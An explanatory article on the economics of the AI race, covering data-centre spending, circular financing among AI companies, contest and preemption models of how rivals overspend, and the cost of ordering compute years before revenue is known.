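# Competitive races between AI developers: financial fragility, shakeouts, and whether rivalry is needed for progress

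## The AI race, its firms and what "unstable" can mean

The AI race is the competition among a few companies to build the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. It took its present shape after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and several younger companies then invested far more in AI and the data centres that run it. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest spenders together put more money into data centres, chips and other long-lived assets than their entire businesses generated in cash.

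Critics of the AI race often claim that rivalry has made the sector fragile, so many of its firms will fail. Defenders often claim that no other arrangement would build the technology, or build it as fast. Both claims can be true, and both depend on who is spending whose money.

### Who builds what, and who pays whom

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, describes the industry as a five-layer cake, and The Week's *The AI bubble* names the companies involved. The bottom layer is electricity. The second is chips. Nvidia designs about 80% of those used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The third layer is data centres. Most belong to or serve the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), while newer specialists known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, rent out AI chips that they have usually bought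 with borrowed money. The fourth layer is the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet's Google DeepMind. The top layer is the software that people use, such as ChatGPT.

Most of the money goes to compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity. In a March 2026 draft of *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) of Columbia Business School estimated the cost of a typical training site. A campus that draws 200 megawatts, as much as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the buildings, $0.4 billion for the power connection and $5.6 billion for the computing equipment.

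Payments run down the layers. A business that uses Anthropic's model Claude pays Anthropic, either by subscription or by the amount of text processed. Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which buy chips from Nvidia, which pays TSMC. So far the surest profits have been near the bottom. Nvidia's annual profit rose from just over $4 billion in 2019 to more than $120 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic could not have paid for the data centres themselves, because they have no public credit rating and could not borrow that much on their own. In Van Nieuwerburgh's account, renting the hyperscalers' machines in effect lets the labs rely on the hyperscalers' credit as well.

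Some suppliers also invest in or lend to customers that then buy from them, which is called circular financing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a loop in which a hyperscaler invests in a lab, the lab spends the capital on cloud computing, mostly from the same hyperscaler, and the bigger training budget then supports a higher valuation at the next funding round. The Week cites an estimate by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, that more than half of the money invested in AI companies between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI companies. Circular financing makes a supplier's sales a poor guide to how much outside customers want the product, though it is not improper in itself. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, compares it with Boeing financing its customers' aircraft.

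"Rival" is an imprecise word for these firms, because one company can be a lab's shareholder, cloud provider, customer and competitor at the same time. Amazon invested early in Anthropic and now sells OpenAI's models too. Microsoft backed OpenAI with $13 billion and uses Anthropic's models in its own assistant, Copilot.

### How much they are spending

Estimates of the cost usually start from capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The four largest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, spent about $410 billion in 2025 and, as of the spring, planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). By the summer, Amazon forecast $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft around $175 billion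 and Meta $130–145 billion, as collected in Hindustan Times' *The new maths* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) gives figures from Van Nieuwerburgh's work that include Oracle and put the five companies' 2026 forecast at $801 billion, compared with $97 billion in 2020.

These totals are less precise than they look. Bloomberg's figure for the four companies in 2025, in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), was $359 billion, about $50 billion below the Financial Times figure. Leases probably explain part of the gap. Accounting rules treat some long leases as purchases, which count as capex, and others as rent, which does not. Microsoft decided in 2026 to assume that its buildings last 25 years instead of 15, and its finance chief told investors that more of its future data-centre leases would count as rent as a result. This lowers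 capex without changing the buildings. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points out that the hyperscaler totals also include spending unrelated to AI and omit private companies and firms outside the United States. They also omit SpaceX, which, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, planned $88 billion of investment for 2026 and $278 billion for its Colossus data centres in 2027.

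The five hyperscalers have also signed contracts that commit them to spending beyond the current year. Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari* details Bloomberg's count from late October 2026, which put these commitments at $3.2 trillion: $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet accounted for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier. Not all of the total is due soon or for AI. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years, and Alphabet's and Amazon's figures include licences for content. However, the count excludes existing debts and some leases already in force.

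Whether this is the largest investment boom in history depends on whether planned spending counts. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft projected AI investment of about 2.8% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, against roughly 2.4% for the railways between 1865 and 1890, and a later version raised the AI figure to 3.6%. Those projections assume that announced data centres will be built. *Financing the AI boom*, by the BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), measured actual spending by mid-2025 and found about 1% of GDP for data centres and chip factories, similar to the American shale boom of the 2010s and half the size of the rise in IT investment during the dot-com years. Spending has since grown a great deal, but the investment that would set a record is still mostly a forecast.

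### Cash, and revenue that is not yet a year's revenue

A company can report a healthy profit while it runs out of cash, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected life but the company pays for it upfront. Free cash flow, which is the cash from operations minus capital expenditure, shows the strain sooner.

*Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports, for example, that Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its capital expenditure was $75.9 billion, leaving free cash flow of minus $33.5 billion. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the same quarter. Over nine months, the five hyperscalers together generated a record $542.9 billion from operations and spent $556.9 billion on capex, a deficit of $14 billion compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year before.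 The firms varied widely, and Microsoft's free cash flow was still comfortably positive in the third quarter.

Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. It is a fair guide to a company's current size, but it is misleading when compared with a full year's costs, because a growing company earned less earlier in the year. Amazon's cloud division had revenue of $46 billion in that third quarter, or $184 billion annualised. But the division had grown 39% in a year, so if growth was steady, its revenue over the twelve months to the end of that quarter was roughly $163 billion. The gap is far wider for a lab. If a company's monthly revenue rises tenfold over a year at a steady rate, its annualised revenue at the end of the year will be more than twice what it earned in that year.

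### Four things "unstable" can mean

People who call the AI race unstable may mean any of four outcomes. The mildest is firm failure, in which a lab or a neocloud goes bankrupt or a stronger company buys it cheaply. In a financial failure, lenders and investors pull back from the whole sector at once, and even sound companies cannot raise money. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability moderate, provided that AI companies met very high earnings expectations. AI share prices fell steeply that autumn. In a technical stall, models stop improving or improve much more slowly. The fourth outcome is unsafe haste, in which companies afraid of losing ground build or release systems they do not adequately understand or control.

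Any of these can happen without the others. A lab can lose its customers to a better lab and close, with no wider damage. Telecoms companies in the dot-com era show financial failure without a technical stall: WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, but the fibre-optic cable stayed in the ground, and by 2003, Goswami notes, bandwidth was cheap enough to support businesses that had been impossible before. A technical stall need not ruin anyone either. If models stopped improving, a lab could cut its spending on training and go on selling the ones it had, and chips would take longer to become obsolete. (Share prices that assume rapid progress would presumably suffer, so the separation here is less clean.)

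Unsafe haste is the most independent of the four kinds of instability, since it could be at its worst when every company is solvent and the technology is advancing quickly. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its business could create "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A financial crash might reduce this danger by slowing everyone down, or might increase it if a lab short of cash cut back on testing. Most calls to slow AI development come from people worried about this kind of instability.

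### The fragility argument

The case that rivalry will end in widespread failure has four steps.

1. AI has room for only a few leading positions, and each carries a very large prize, meaning the profit that a firm expects from holding it.
2. Every entrant pays its costs whether or not it wins. Each therefore spends to keep up with the others, and together they spend more than would maximise the sector's joint profit.
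3. Data centres take years to build, so firms must commit before they know what revenue will come, and the sums are now so large that they commit with borrowed money and long leases.
4. If revenue disappoints, the payments still fall due. Because the firms are one another's customers, suppliers and shareholders, a shortfall at one weakens the rest, and many fail.

Goswami calls the second step a strategic trap: falling behind threatens a large firm's survival, while overspending only loses it money, so investing heavily is the better choice whatever rivals do. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reasoned similarly in October 2025. In CNA's *Tech leaders ramp up AI spending*, he describes the worst case of over-investing as "some loss and depreciation" in capacity that Meta would later grow into. That is believable for a company with Meta's advertising profits, but much less so for the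 listed neoclouds, whose combined borrowing of $100 billion is nine times their annual revenue. For them, overspending also threatens survival, so Goswami's argument is most convincing for the firms best able to absorb the losses.

The first step is also open to doubt. The lead among the labs passed from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic within about half a year, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic says in Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* that a single dominant lab would be the greater worry. If several labs can prosper, coming first is worth less and the pressure to overspend should ease. But when a lead lasts only a few months, no lab has a reason to stop spending.

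Demand, as well as rivalry, could explain the spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that even $220 billion of capital spending would not give the company enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027. A company with no competitors would also build if it couldn't meet demand. Jassy's point is a strong one, though some of those customers are labs that Amazon and its peers finance, and others are start-ups that depend on venture capital.

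What would count as disappointing revenue, in the fourth step? *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) offers a simplified payback condition for AI infrastructure:

AI revenue per year ≥ C/L + O + rK

Here C is capital expenditure, L the useful life of the equipment in years, O the yearly cost of power, staff and maintenance, K the capital invested and r the yearly cost of that capital. As an illustration, if capital costs 8% a year, the buildings and power connection last 20 years and the computing equipment lasts five, Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus must bring in about $1.9 billion a year before it pays for any electricity or staff. If the equipment is worth running for only three years, the figure is nearly $2.7 billion. Competition makes the condition harder to meet, because rivals' better chips shorten L and their price cuts reduce revenue.

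### The necessity argument

The case that the race is indispensable is shorter, and its supporters seldom spell it out.

1. Frontier AI costs tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, most of it due before anyone knows whether the result will sell.
2. Investors and managers will not put up such sums, or work at such a pace, for the expected return alone. They do it because they fear what happens if a rival gets there first.
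3. Only competition between companies produces that fear.
4. So without the race the technology would not exist, or would arrive much later.

The two endings of the last step are very different claims. "Would not exist" is false if any other arrangement, such as a public programme, a joint venture or a patient monopolist, could have produced the same result. "Would arrive later" could still be true in that case, and then it matters how long the delay would be and whether it would be a loss.

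There is decent evidence that rivals influence one another. When the big technology companies raised their budgets in the summer of 2025, the analyst Nikhil Lai said that OpenAI had forced Google's hand, according to Finansavisen's *Techgigantene åpner lommeboken for kunstig intelligens* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. His remark supports the second step for one company at one moment. It does not show that Google would otherwise have left the technology alone, and it does not support the third step. Jassy's queue of customers also complicates the argument, because if demand is strong enough to justify the data centres, fear is not the only possible reason to fund them.

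Both arguments assume that fear of rivals makes companies spend more than they otherwise would, but they disagree about whether the extra spending is wasteful. "Over-investment" means spending above some benchmark, which could be the level that maximises the sector's joint profit or the level that maximises the total benefit to society. Spending may well be above the first level, because much of what one firm gains it takes from another. The same spending could be about right for society, or even too low, since customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it, and one lab's discoveries help others that paid nothing towards them. It could also be much too high for society if haste makes the systems dangerous. Investors' returns therefore don't show whether society benefited, since investors could lose most of their money in a race that left everyone else better off or make a fortune from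 one that didn't.

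## Why rivals together spend more than a single investor would

Separate owners of frontier labs spend money to take customers from one another, which an investor who owned every lab would have no reason to do. Economists call a rivalry like this, in which the losers don't get their money back, a contest, and they have a standard way of estimating how much the rivals spend on it.

### The standard contest

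Gordon Tullock proposed the usual version in 1980, and Corchón sets out its properties in *The theory of contests*. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a firm that spends $200 billion of a $600 billion total has one chance in three. The same formula describes a market that firms divide, if a firm's "chance" is read as its share of the profit.

Call the prize V, one firm's spending x and its rivals' combined spending B. The firm's expected profit is

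V × x/(x + B) − x

One more dollar of spending raises the expected winnings by VB/(x + B)². The firm should keep spending until that gain has fallen to exactly one dollar. If there are n identical firms, B equals (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes (n − 1)V/(n²x) = 1. It follows that

- each firm spends (n − 1)V/n²
- all the firms together spend (n − 1)V/n

The table shows this calculation for a $900 billion prize. The last column shows the result if the prize turns out to be worth half as much after the money has been spent.

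| Firms | Each spends | Total spending | Joint profit, prize of $900bn | Joint profit, prize of $450bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $225bn | $450bn | $450bn | 0 |
| 3 | $200bn | $600bn | $300bn | −$150bn |
| 5 | $144bn | $720bn | $180bn | −$270bn |

Each firm spends less when it has more rivals, but their total spending rises towards the value of the prize. When n firms compete for a prize they expect to be worth V, their joint profit is V/n, which is also how far the prize can fall short of that estimate before they lose money between them. That margin is half the expected prize for two firms and only a fifth for five.

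Who bears the loss depends on how the market divides. If three firms that each spent $200 billion split a $450 billion prize equally, each loses $50 billion. If one firm takes it all, that firm makes $250 billion and the other two lose $200 billion each. If they had known the prize's true value in advance, the three would have spent $300 billion in total instead of $600 billion.

The number of firms also varies. In Corchón's survey, firms keep entering until the expected profit of each, V/n², falls to what it could earn elsewhere. With a $900 billion prize, three firms enter if each could earn $100 billion elsewhere, and five enter if each could earn $36 billion.

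This simple version leaves out the value that data centres and training runs produce. It assumes that spending only decides who wins, so a single owner would spend next to nothing and the entire outlay is waste from the firms' point of view. Corchón covers this by letting the prize grow with total spending. If every dollar adds 50 cents to the prize, three firms spend $1.2 trillion instead of $600 billion, the prize grows to $1.5 trillion, and their joint profit is still $300 billion. A single owner would still spend next to nothing, because each dollar brings in only 50 cents. In reality the first data centres presumably return more than they cost, so a single owner would build some, and only the spending beyond that level is excessive for the sector.

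The result also depends on how reliably money buys a lead, since firms have less reason to spend if luck or talent matters more than budget. This can be modeled by raising each firm's spending to a power below one before calculating its chance of winning. With a power of one half, three firms spend $300 billion on the $900 billion prize instead of $600 billion. AI is probably closer to the case where money reliably buys a lead. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) notes that investment is less uncertain because of "scaling laws", the regularities by which models improve predictably as developers use more compute to train them. A lab has a stronger reason to spend its next $10 billion if it knows roughly what the money will buy.

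### One winner or several

Unlike Tullock's contest, which gives the smaller spender a chance, an all-pay auction gives the whole prize to the highest spender, and everyone still pays. Firms have to make their spending unpredictable, because a rival that knew how much a firm would spend could spend slightly more. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) proved that when the leading contenders are equal, their total expected spending equals the value of the prize and each expects zero profit.

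With two firms and a $900 billion prize, each firm is equally likely to spend any amount between nothing and $900 billion. Their combined spending averages $900 billion, but half the time it exceeds the value of the prize. Overspending in a particular race therefore doesn't prove that anyone miscalculated.

Inequality between the firms reduces the waste. Suppose the prize is worth $900 billion to one firm and $600 billion to the other, perhaps because the first has more customers to sell to. Their combined expected spending is $500 billion. The stronger firm expects to make $300 billion, and the weaker one expects to break even. If both firms valued the prize at $600 billion, their combined expected spending would be $600 billion. However, Kirkegaard (2010) showed in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* that this effect depends on each firm knowing how strong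 the others are, and labs don't know this about rivals that keep their best models unreleased.

Spending can fall much further when several firms can win. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2022), in *And the first runner-up is*, studied contests with k equal prizes of value w, and found that firms behave as if they were competing for a single prize worth w(n − k)/(n − 1). If five firms compete for three prizes of $300 billion instead of one of $900 billion, total spending falls from $720 billion to $120 billion, because most of the firms will win a prize anyway.

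The size of that drop is specific to the rule their contest uses to pick winners. *Multiple-Prize Contests* (Sisak, 2009) reviews the wider literature and concludes that a first prize always encourages effort, while second and later prizes may increase or reduce it. According to *The optimal allocation of prizes in contests*, one big prize draws out the most effort when costs rise in proportion to effort or more slowly, but several prizes may draw out more when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Shortages of chips and electricity could put AI in the second group, so having several profitable labs would not guarantee a calmer race.

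People in laboratory experiments often spend more than the theory predicts. Allison, Lepore and Shafran (2016), in *Prize Scarcity and Bidding Behavior in All-Pay Contests with Multiple Prizes*, found that this excess disappeared when they added prizes for the same number of players. It persisted when they increased prizes and players in proportion, which suggests that scarcity of prizes drives it. Overconfidence is another possible cause. In *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* (2025), players who overrate the effect of their own spending can together spend more than the prize is worth, and overconfidence always attracts more entrants. (Beyond a certain point, though, more overconfidence makes players spend less, presumably because they think a small effort will do.)

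### Is investing always the best reply?

Goswami describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm does better by investing, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. He scores the outcomes for two firms from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both invest heavily, each gets 2. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one invests heavily, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A firm therefore scores higher by investing whether its rival invests (2 rather than 1) or holds back (4 rather than 3). The argument depends on the assumption that these scores describe real firms.

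The assumption fails if expanding costs too much. Suppose five firms each decide whether to pay for a major expansion. Those that pay share the $900 billion prize equally and the rest get nothing, but if nobody pays, all five share it using what they already have. A firm whose four rivals all invest gains $180 billion, minus the cost, by joining them. Investing is therefore the best choice whatever the rivals do only if the expansion costs less than $180 billion. At $250 billion, the third investor still profits, but the fourth and fifth would lose money. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, since some firms should invest and others should not, but no firm wants to be one of those that give up.

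The threshold is higher for a firm with an existing business to protect. If staying out would also cost it $100 billion of existing profits, it should match its rivals at any cost up to $280 billion. This may be why the argument seems natural to executives at Google, whose search business is exposed to competition from chatbots, and why it applies poorly to a start-up that would lose only its chance of winning.

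Firms can also choose how much to invest, which a yes-or-no table doesn't show. In Tullock's contest for a prize worth V, a firm's best reply to rivals' combined spending of B is √(VB) − B, or nothing once B reaches V. With a $900 billion prize, a firm should spend $200 billion if its rivals spend $100 billion, and $225 billion if they spend $225 billion. If they spend $625 billion, it should spend only $125 billion, and if they spend $900 billion, it should spend nothing. A rival's bigger budget is a reason to spend more only while rivals' combined spending is below a quarter of the prize.

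If hyperscalers keep raising their budgets in response to one another, they probably believe either that the prize is several times larger than what they are spending or that it has grown. Rising demand could lead them to believe it has grown even without any rivalry.

Goswami acknowledges that the prisoner's dilemma is an approximation. One firm's heavy spending makes talent and chips scarcer for the others, so catching up later costs more, which strengthens the case for investing now. The case weakens if extra spending yields smaller improvements or if followers can copy leaders cheaply. According to Goswami, developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have repeatedly come within about six months of the best models. A company that can have a model about six months behind the best for a small fraction of the cost has avoided the worst outcome in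 the dilemma.

Corchón shows that equal firms would all gain from a ban on the contest, since each would keep the same chance of winning and save the money it would have spent. But when firms are unequal, the strongest may prefer to compete. In a two-firm example, a firm does better in the contest than with a free 50% chance of winning if it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as its rival does.

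### Too much for the firms, or for everyone

Spending that lowers the firms' joint profit, the benchmark used so far, can still benefit society as a whole if customers gain enough from it. Suppose a single owner would have spent $250 billion and three rivals together spend $600 billion, with no increase in the sector's revenue. Shareholders lose the additional $350 billion. If that extra spending also gives customers better services, worth $500 billion more to them than they pay, society is $150 billion better off. If the improvement is worth only $100 billion, society is $250 billion worse off.

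Corchón makes a similar distinction between types of contest. A planner who cared about general welfare would stop companies from fighting over an existing monopoly, but might subsidise a contest in research and development, because the effort produces something useful.

Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, argues that people invest more in education than a planner would choose. He splits a person's earnings into a part that comes from being productive and a part that comes from being better than average. Each person treats the average as fixed and studies to get ahead of it, but when everybody does so, the average rises and the second kind of gain vanishes. Kuhle applies this reasoning to AI companies by analogy. If the returns to a smarter model rise steeply enough, firms will invest up to their borrowing limit. He gives the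 example of Google, whose planned AI spending for 2026 exceeded its 2025 cash flow.

His planner, however, counts only the earnings and costs of the people in the race. It leaves out customers' gains, harm from unsafe systems, and the benefits that others get for free from one firm's research (spillovers). Without estimates of these, contest models can show why the sector's profits might suffer, but not whether the world is investing too much in AI.

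### Will a few firms take most of the profit?

All these calculations start from the premise that there is a large prize only a few firms can win. The best argument for it is that training a frontier model is expensive but running it for one more customer is cheap, so the company with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer. Korinek and Vipra add that one model can serve many industries, which gives its owner a further advantage over specialists. They also note that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year, and that few organisations could afford to keep up if this went on.

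Yet the market they observed in November 2024 was crowded. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had taken 69% of spending on generative AI. A year later, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in under 20 months. Many observers said prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of interchangeable products undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of serving the next customer, leaving nothing to pay for training.

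That situation can't last if every lab must keep paying for new models. Weaker labs may leave and the survivors may raise their prices, which would justify Korinek and Vipra's concern about concentration. Alternatively, free models may keep prices low permanently.

Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* argues that AI prices will stay low permanently because cheap Chinese models are good enough for nearly everything people want from AI. Hardly anyone needs the expensive models, it argues, and OpenAI and Anthropic cannot earn trillions by selling cheap ones. Goswami makes a more careful version of the argument, in which a lab can charge more than the free alternative, but the free alternative keeps improving. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Most of that decline came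 from more efficient software, and competition played a secondary role.

The price of old capabilities can fall while the price of new ones stays high. Developers who use these models pay by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists OpenAI's o1-preview at $60 per million output tokens in January 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50 in July 2026. The price of top models fell by only a sixth over 18 months of intense competition, though a token from the newer model is worth far more.

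Token prices can mislead, because some models use many more tokens to reach an answer. Taboga therefore also compares the cost of running the same set of tests:

| Model | Developer | Open weights? | Cost of the tests, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | No | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | No | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Yes | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | Yes | $712 |

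GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model until Kimi K3 appeared. It scored about five points below the best closed model on a widely used index and cost an eighth as much as Fable 5. Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier in both performance and price, so customers save the most if they can accept a model that is somewhat behind.

Many customers evidently cannot switch to cheaper open-weight models, or prefer not to. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. In mid-April 2026, open-weight models processed 48% of the tokens there and earned 15% of the money, so a token from a closed model brought in about five times as much on average. *State of AI* (2026), also using OpenRouter data, found almost no relation between a model's price and its total use, and concluded that customers use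 closed models for valuable work and open ones for cheap, high-volume tasks. That finding doesn't establish that customers care little about price, because better models tend to cost more, and customers may care a good deal about price and still pay extra for quality. OpenRouter's users are also developers who want a choice of models, so they may switch more readily than a bank or a hospital would.

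Popularity doesn't guarantee profit for developers of open models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that five models, led by DeepSeek's, accounted for 87% of demand in one sample of requests. But many competing hosts sell access to the same open weights, as *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) describes. A developer that tried to charge much more than the cost of renting chips would lose customers to hosts that had paid nothing for training.

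For large businesses, the difficulty of changing suppliers may matter more than price. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (draft, October 2025) argued that companies spend months connecting a model to their systems, write instructions tailored to it and build security checks around it, so today's leaders could keep their customers even after better alternatives appear. The draft called this the most likely outcome on the assumption that models were reaching a plateau, but models have improved a great deal since.

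Customers also moved between developers. By spring 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses after its coding tool became popular, and it had reached its year-end target of $30 billion in annualised revenue eight months early. Several corporate technology teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model, and executives at several Wall Street banks wanted to offer their staff more than one. This is good evidence against a permanent winner but much weaker evidence against a small group of winners, because OpenAI lost its lead to another well-funded American lab.

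Share prices give a rough indication of which companies stand to lose from cheap models. In the days around Kimi K3's release in July 2026, shares in Zhipu AI fell 35% and those in its Chinese rival MiniMax fell 17%, while futures tied to OpenAI and Anthropic fell only 5% and 2%. Taboga doesn't attribute these declines to Kimi K3, because the release overlapped with a broader fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. But he finds the pattern consistent with his view that open models move profits around the industry instead of eliminating them. The labs most at risk sell a model and little else. Companies with established products, customer relationships and enough computers to serve all their customers are safer. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand.

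If Taboga is right, the prize differs between competitors. A hyperscaler can earn money by renting out compute whichever model its customers prefer, so its spending is partly a bet on AI use in general. A lab without other products needs its own model to stay far enough ahead to charge a premium, and it has to spend again to keep that lead with every new generation of models.

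## Why capacity must be bought before the revenue exists

A lab has to order most of its compute a year or more before it knows how much customers will pay for. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away, and rivals can take them. If it orders too much, it owes money for machines it cannot fully use.

### How far ahead labs order

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts the company's usual lead time at 12 to 18 months. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that, as well as chips, a new site can need a grid connection, upgrades to the surrounding network and extra power generation, and that the chips earn nothing until all of these are ready.

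Renting compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, doesn't remove the problem, because data centre owners want long contracts. Anthropic's contracts run to July 2033 with Google and to April 2036 with Amazon. Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than it promised, according to a confidential draft of its share prospectus quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). So a company has to commit to seven to ten years of spending even though it finds it hard to forecast next year's revenue.

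A lab that needs more computing capacity can sometimes buy it at short notice, but at a higher price. In the third quarter of 2026, demand for Anthropic's models exceeded its capacity, so it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at rates well above those in its long-term contracts.

### The value of waiting

When a firm can't recover the money it invests and is unsure of future demand, it often does better to wait, even if the investment looks profitable today. Economists call the gain from waiting option value. Pindyck (1990) illustrated it with a simple factory example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, and he and Dixit later wrote the first detailed book on the theory.

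In a simple example, a factory costs $800 and makes one unit a year forever at no further cost. A unit sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year, it can build only if the price rises. It then has a 50% chance of making an $850 profit and otherwise makes nothing, so its expected profit is worth $386 today. Waiting is the better choice even though the firm gives up a year's sales.

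Pindyck adds that waiting makes less sense if a competitor may enter a market with room for only one firm. The table extends his example to show how likely entry must be for investing now to be better than waiting. It assumes that a rival who enters during the year of waiting takes the whole market.

| Cost of the factory | Profit from building now | Value of waiting, no rival | Build now if the chance of being beaten exceeds |
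|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $500 | $477 | 0% |
| $800 | $300 | $386 | 22% |
| $1,000 | $100 | $295 | 66% |
| $1,200 | −$100 | $205 | never |

At $600 the firm should build immediately even without competitors, because the sales it would miss by waiting are worth more than the information it would gain. AI companies with queues of customers may be in that position. At $1,200 the firm should wait even if a rival is likely to beat it, because the rival can take away only the gain from waiting. But if being beaten would also cost the firm $200 of profit elsewhere, it should build once it thinks the chance of being beaten is above 75%, even though it expects to lose $100 by building.

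### The fear of coming second

The rival in that example moves at a random time. If both firms can choose when to invest, each has a reason to invest slightly before the other. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) worked out the outcome for two firms in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*.

Suppose a technology costs $600 million to adopt today and gets $100 million cheaper every year. The first firm to adopt it earns $500 million before paying that cost, and the second makes $200 million after all its costs. Ignoring interest, a firm that was sure of going first might wait five years, until the cost had fallen to $100 million, and make $400 million. But its rival would then plan to adopt a little sooner, and the firm would respond by moving its own date earlier still. They would stop moving the date forward at year three, when the cost is $300 million and going first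 earns $200 million, the same as going second and half what the leader could have made if it had been safe to wait.

Fudenberg and Tirole found that this equalising of profits does not generally extend to larger groups of firms, and that both firms may wait and adopt late if going first brings only a small advantage. Steven Grenadier's 1996 model adds uncertainty about demand. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* explains that firms in this model wait if the option value of waiting exceeds the advantage of moving first and rush in if it doesn't.

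Labs and hyperscalers add capacity repeatedly, so a model with repeated investment fits them better. In *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024), when firms follow simple rules about the price at which they expand, they pre-empt one another until new investment earns no more than its cost of capital. But the same model has other equilibria in which firms hold back and keep some of the value of waiting, so rivalry can destroy that value but does not always do so.

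Firms sometimes do better by moving second. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) shows that when early entrants create benefits for followers, each firm hopes the other will go first and both enter too late. AI developers that wait get some of these benefits, since they can copy methods and buy better chips later. But a rival that reserves a data centre keeps it for years, so the pressure to move early is probably stronger for compute than for research, where results tend to leak.

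Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the theory to the release of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Tan assumes that a disaster would hurt every developer equally. If a rival will release its system anyway, a developer faces the same danger whether it goes first or second, so only the advantage of being first affects its choice. Tan concludes that a greater danger would not slow the race.

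That conclusion holds only if second place is worth almost nothing and one developer's restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. So far, labs that lost the lead have stayed in business and sometimes regained it. Tan contrasts this conclusion with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who studied developers choosing before a race has started and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first.

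### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year and orders its compute two years ahead. It expects revenue to triple each year, so it plans for $90 billion, nine times its current revenue. Amodei gave Patel a stylised example of a lab that spends $100 billion on compute, half for training and half to serve customers who pay $150 billion. At the same ratio of compute spending to revenue, the first lab would order $60 billion of compute a year.

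If revenue only doubles each year, it reaches $40 billion, which supports about $27 billion of compute in those proportions. The lab then has 2.25 times the capacity it can pay for and is losing $20 billion a year before paying its staff. The excess grows with the lead time. With the same mistake, a lab that orders one year ahead has 1.5 times the capacity it can pay for, and a lab that orders three years ahead has nearly 3.4 times.

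Spare compute still has some value because the lab can use it to train better models. However, Amodei expects diminishing returns from extra training, and revenue from a better model next year would come too late to cover this year's costs.

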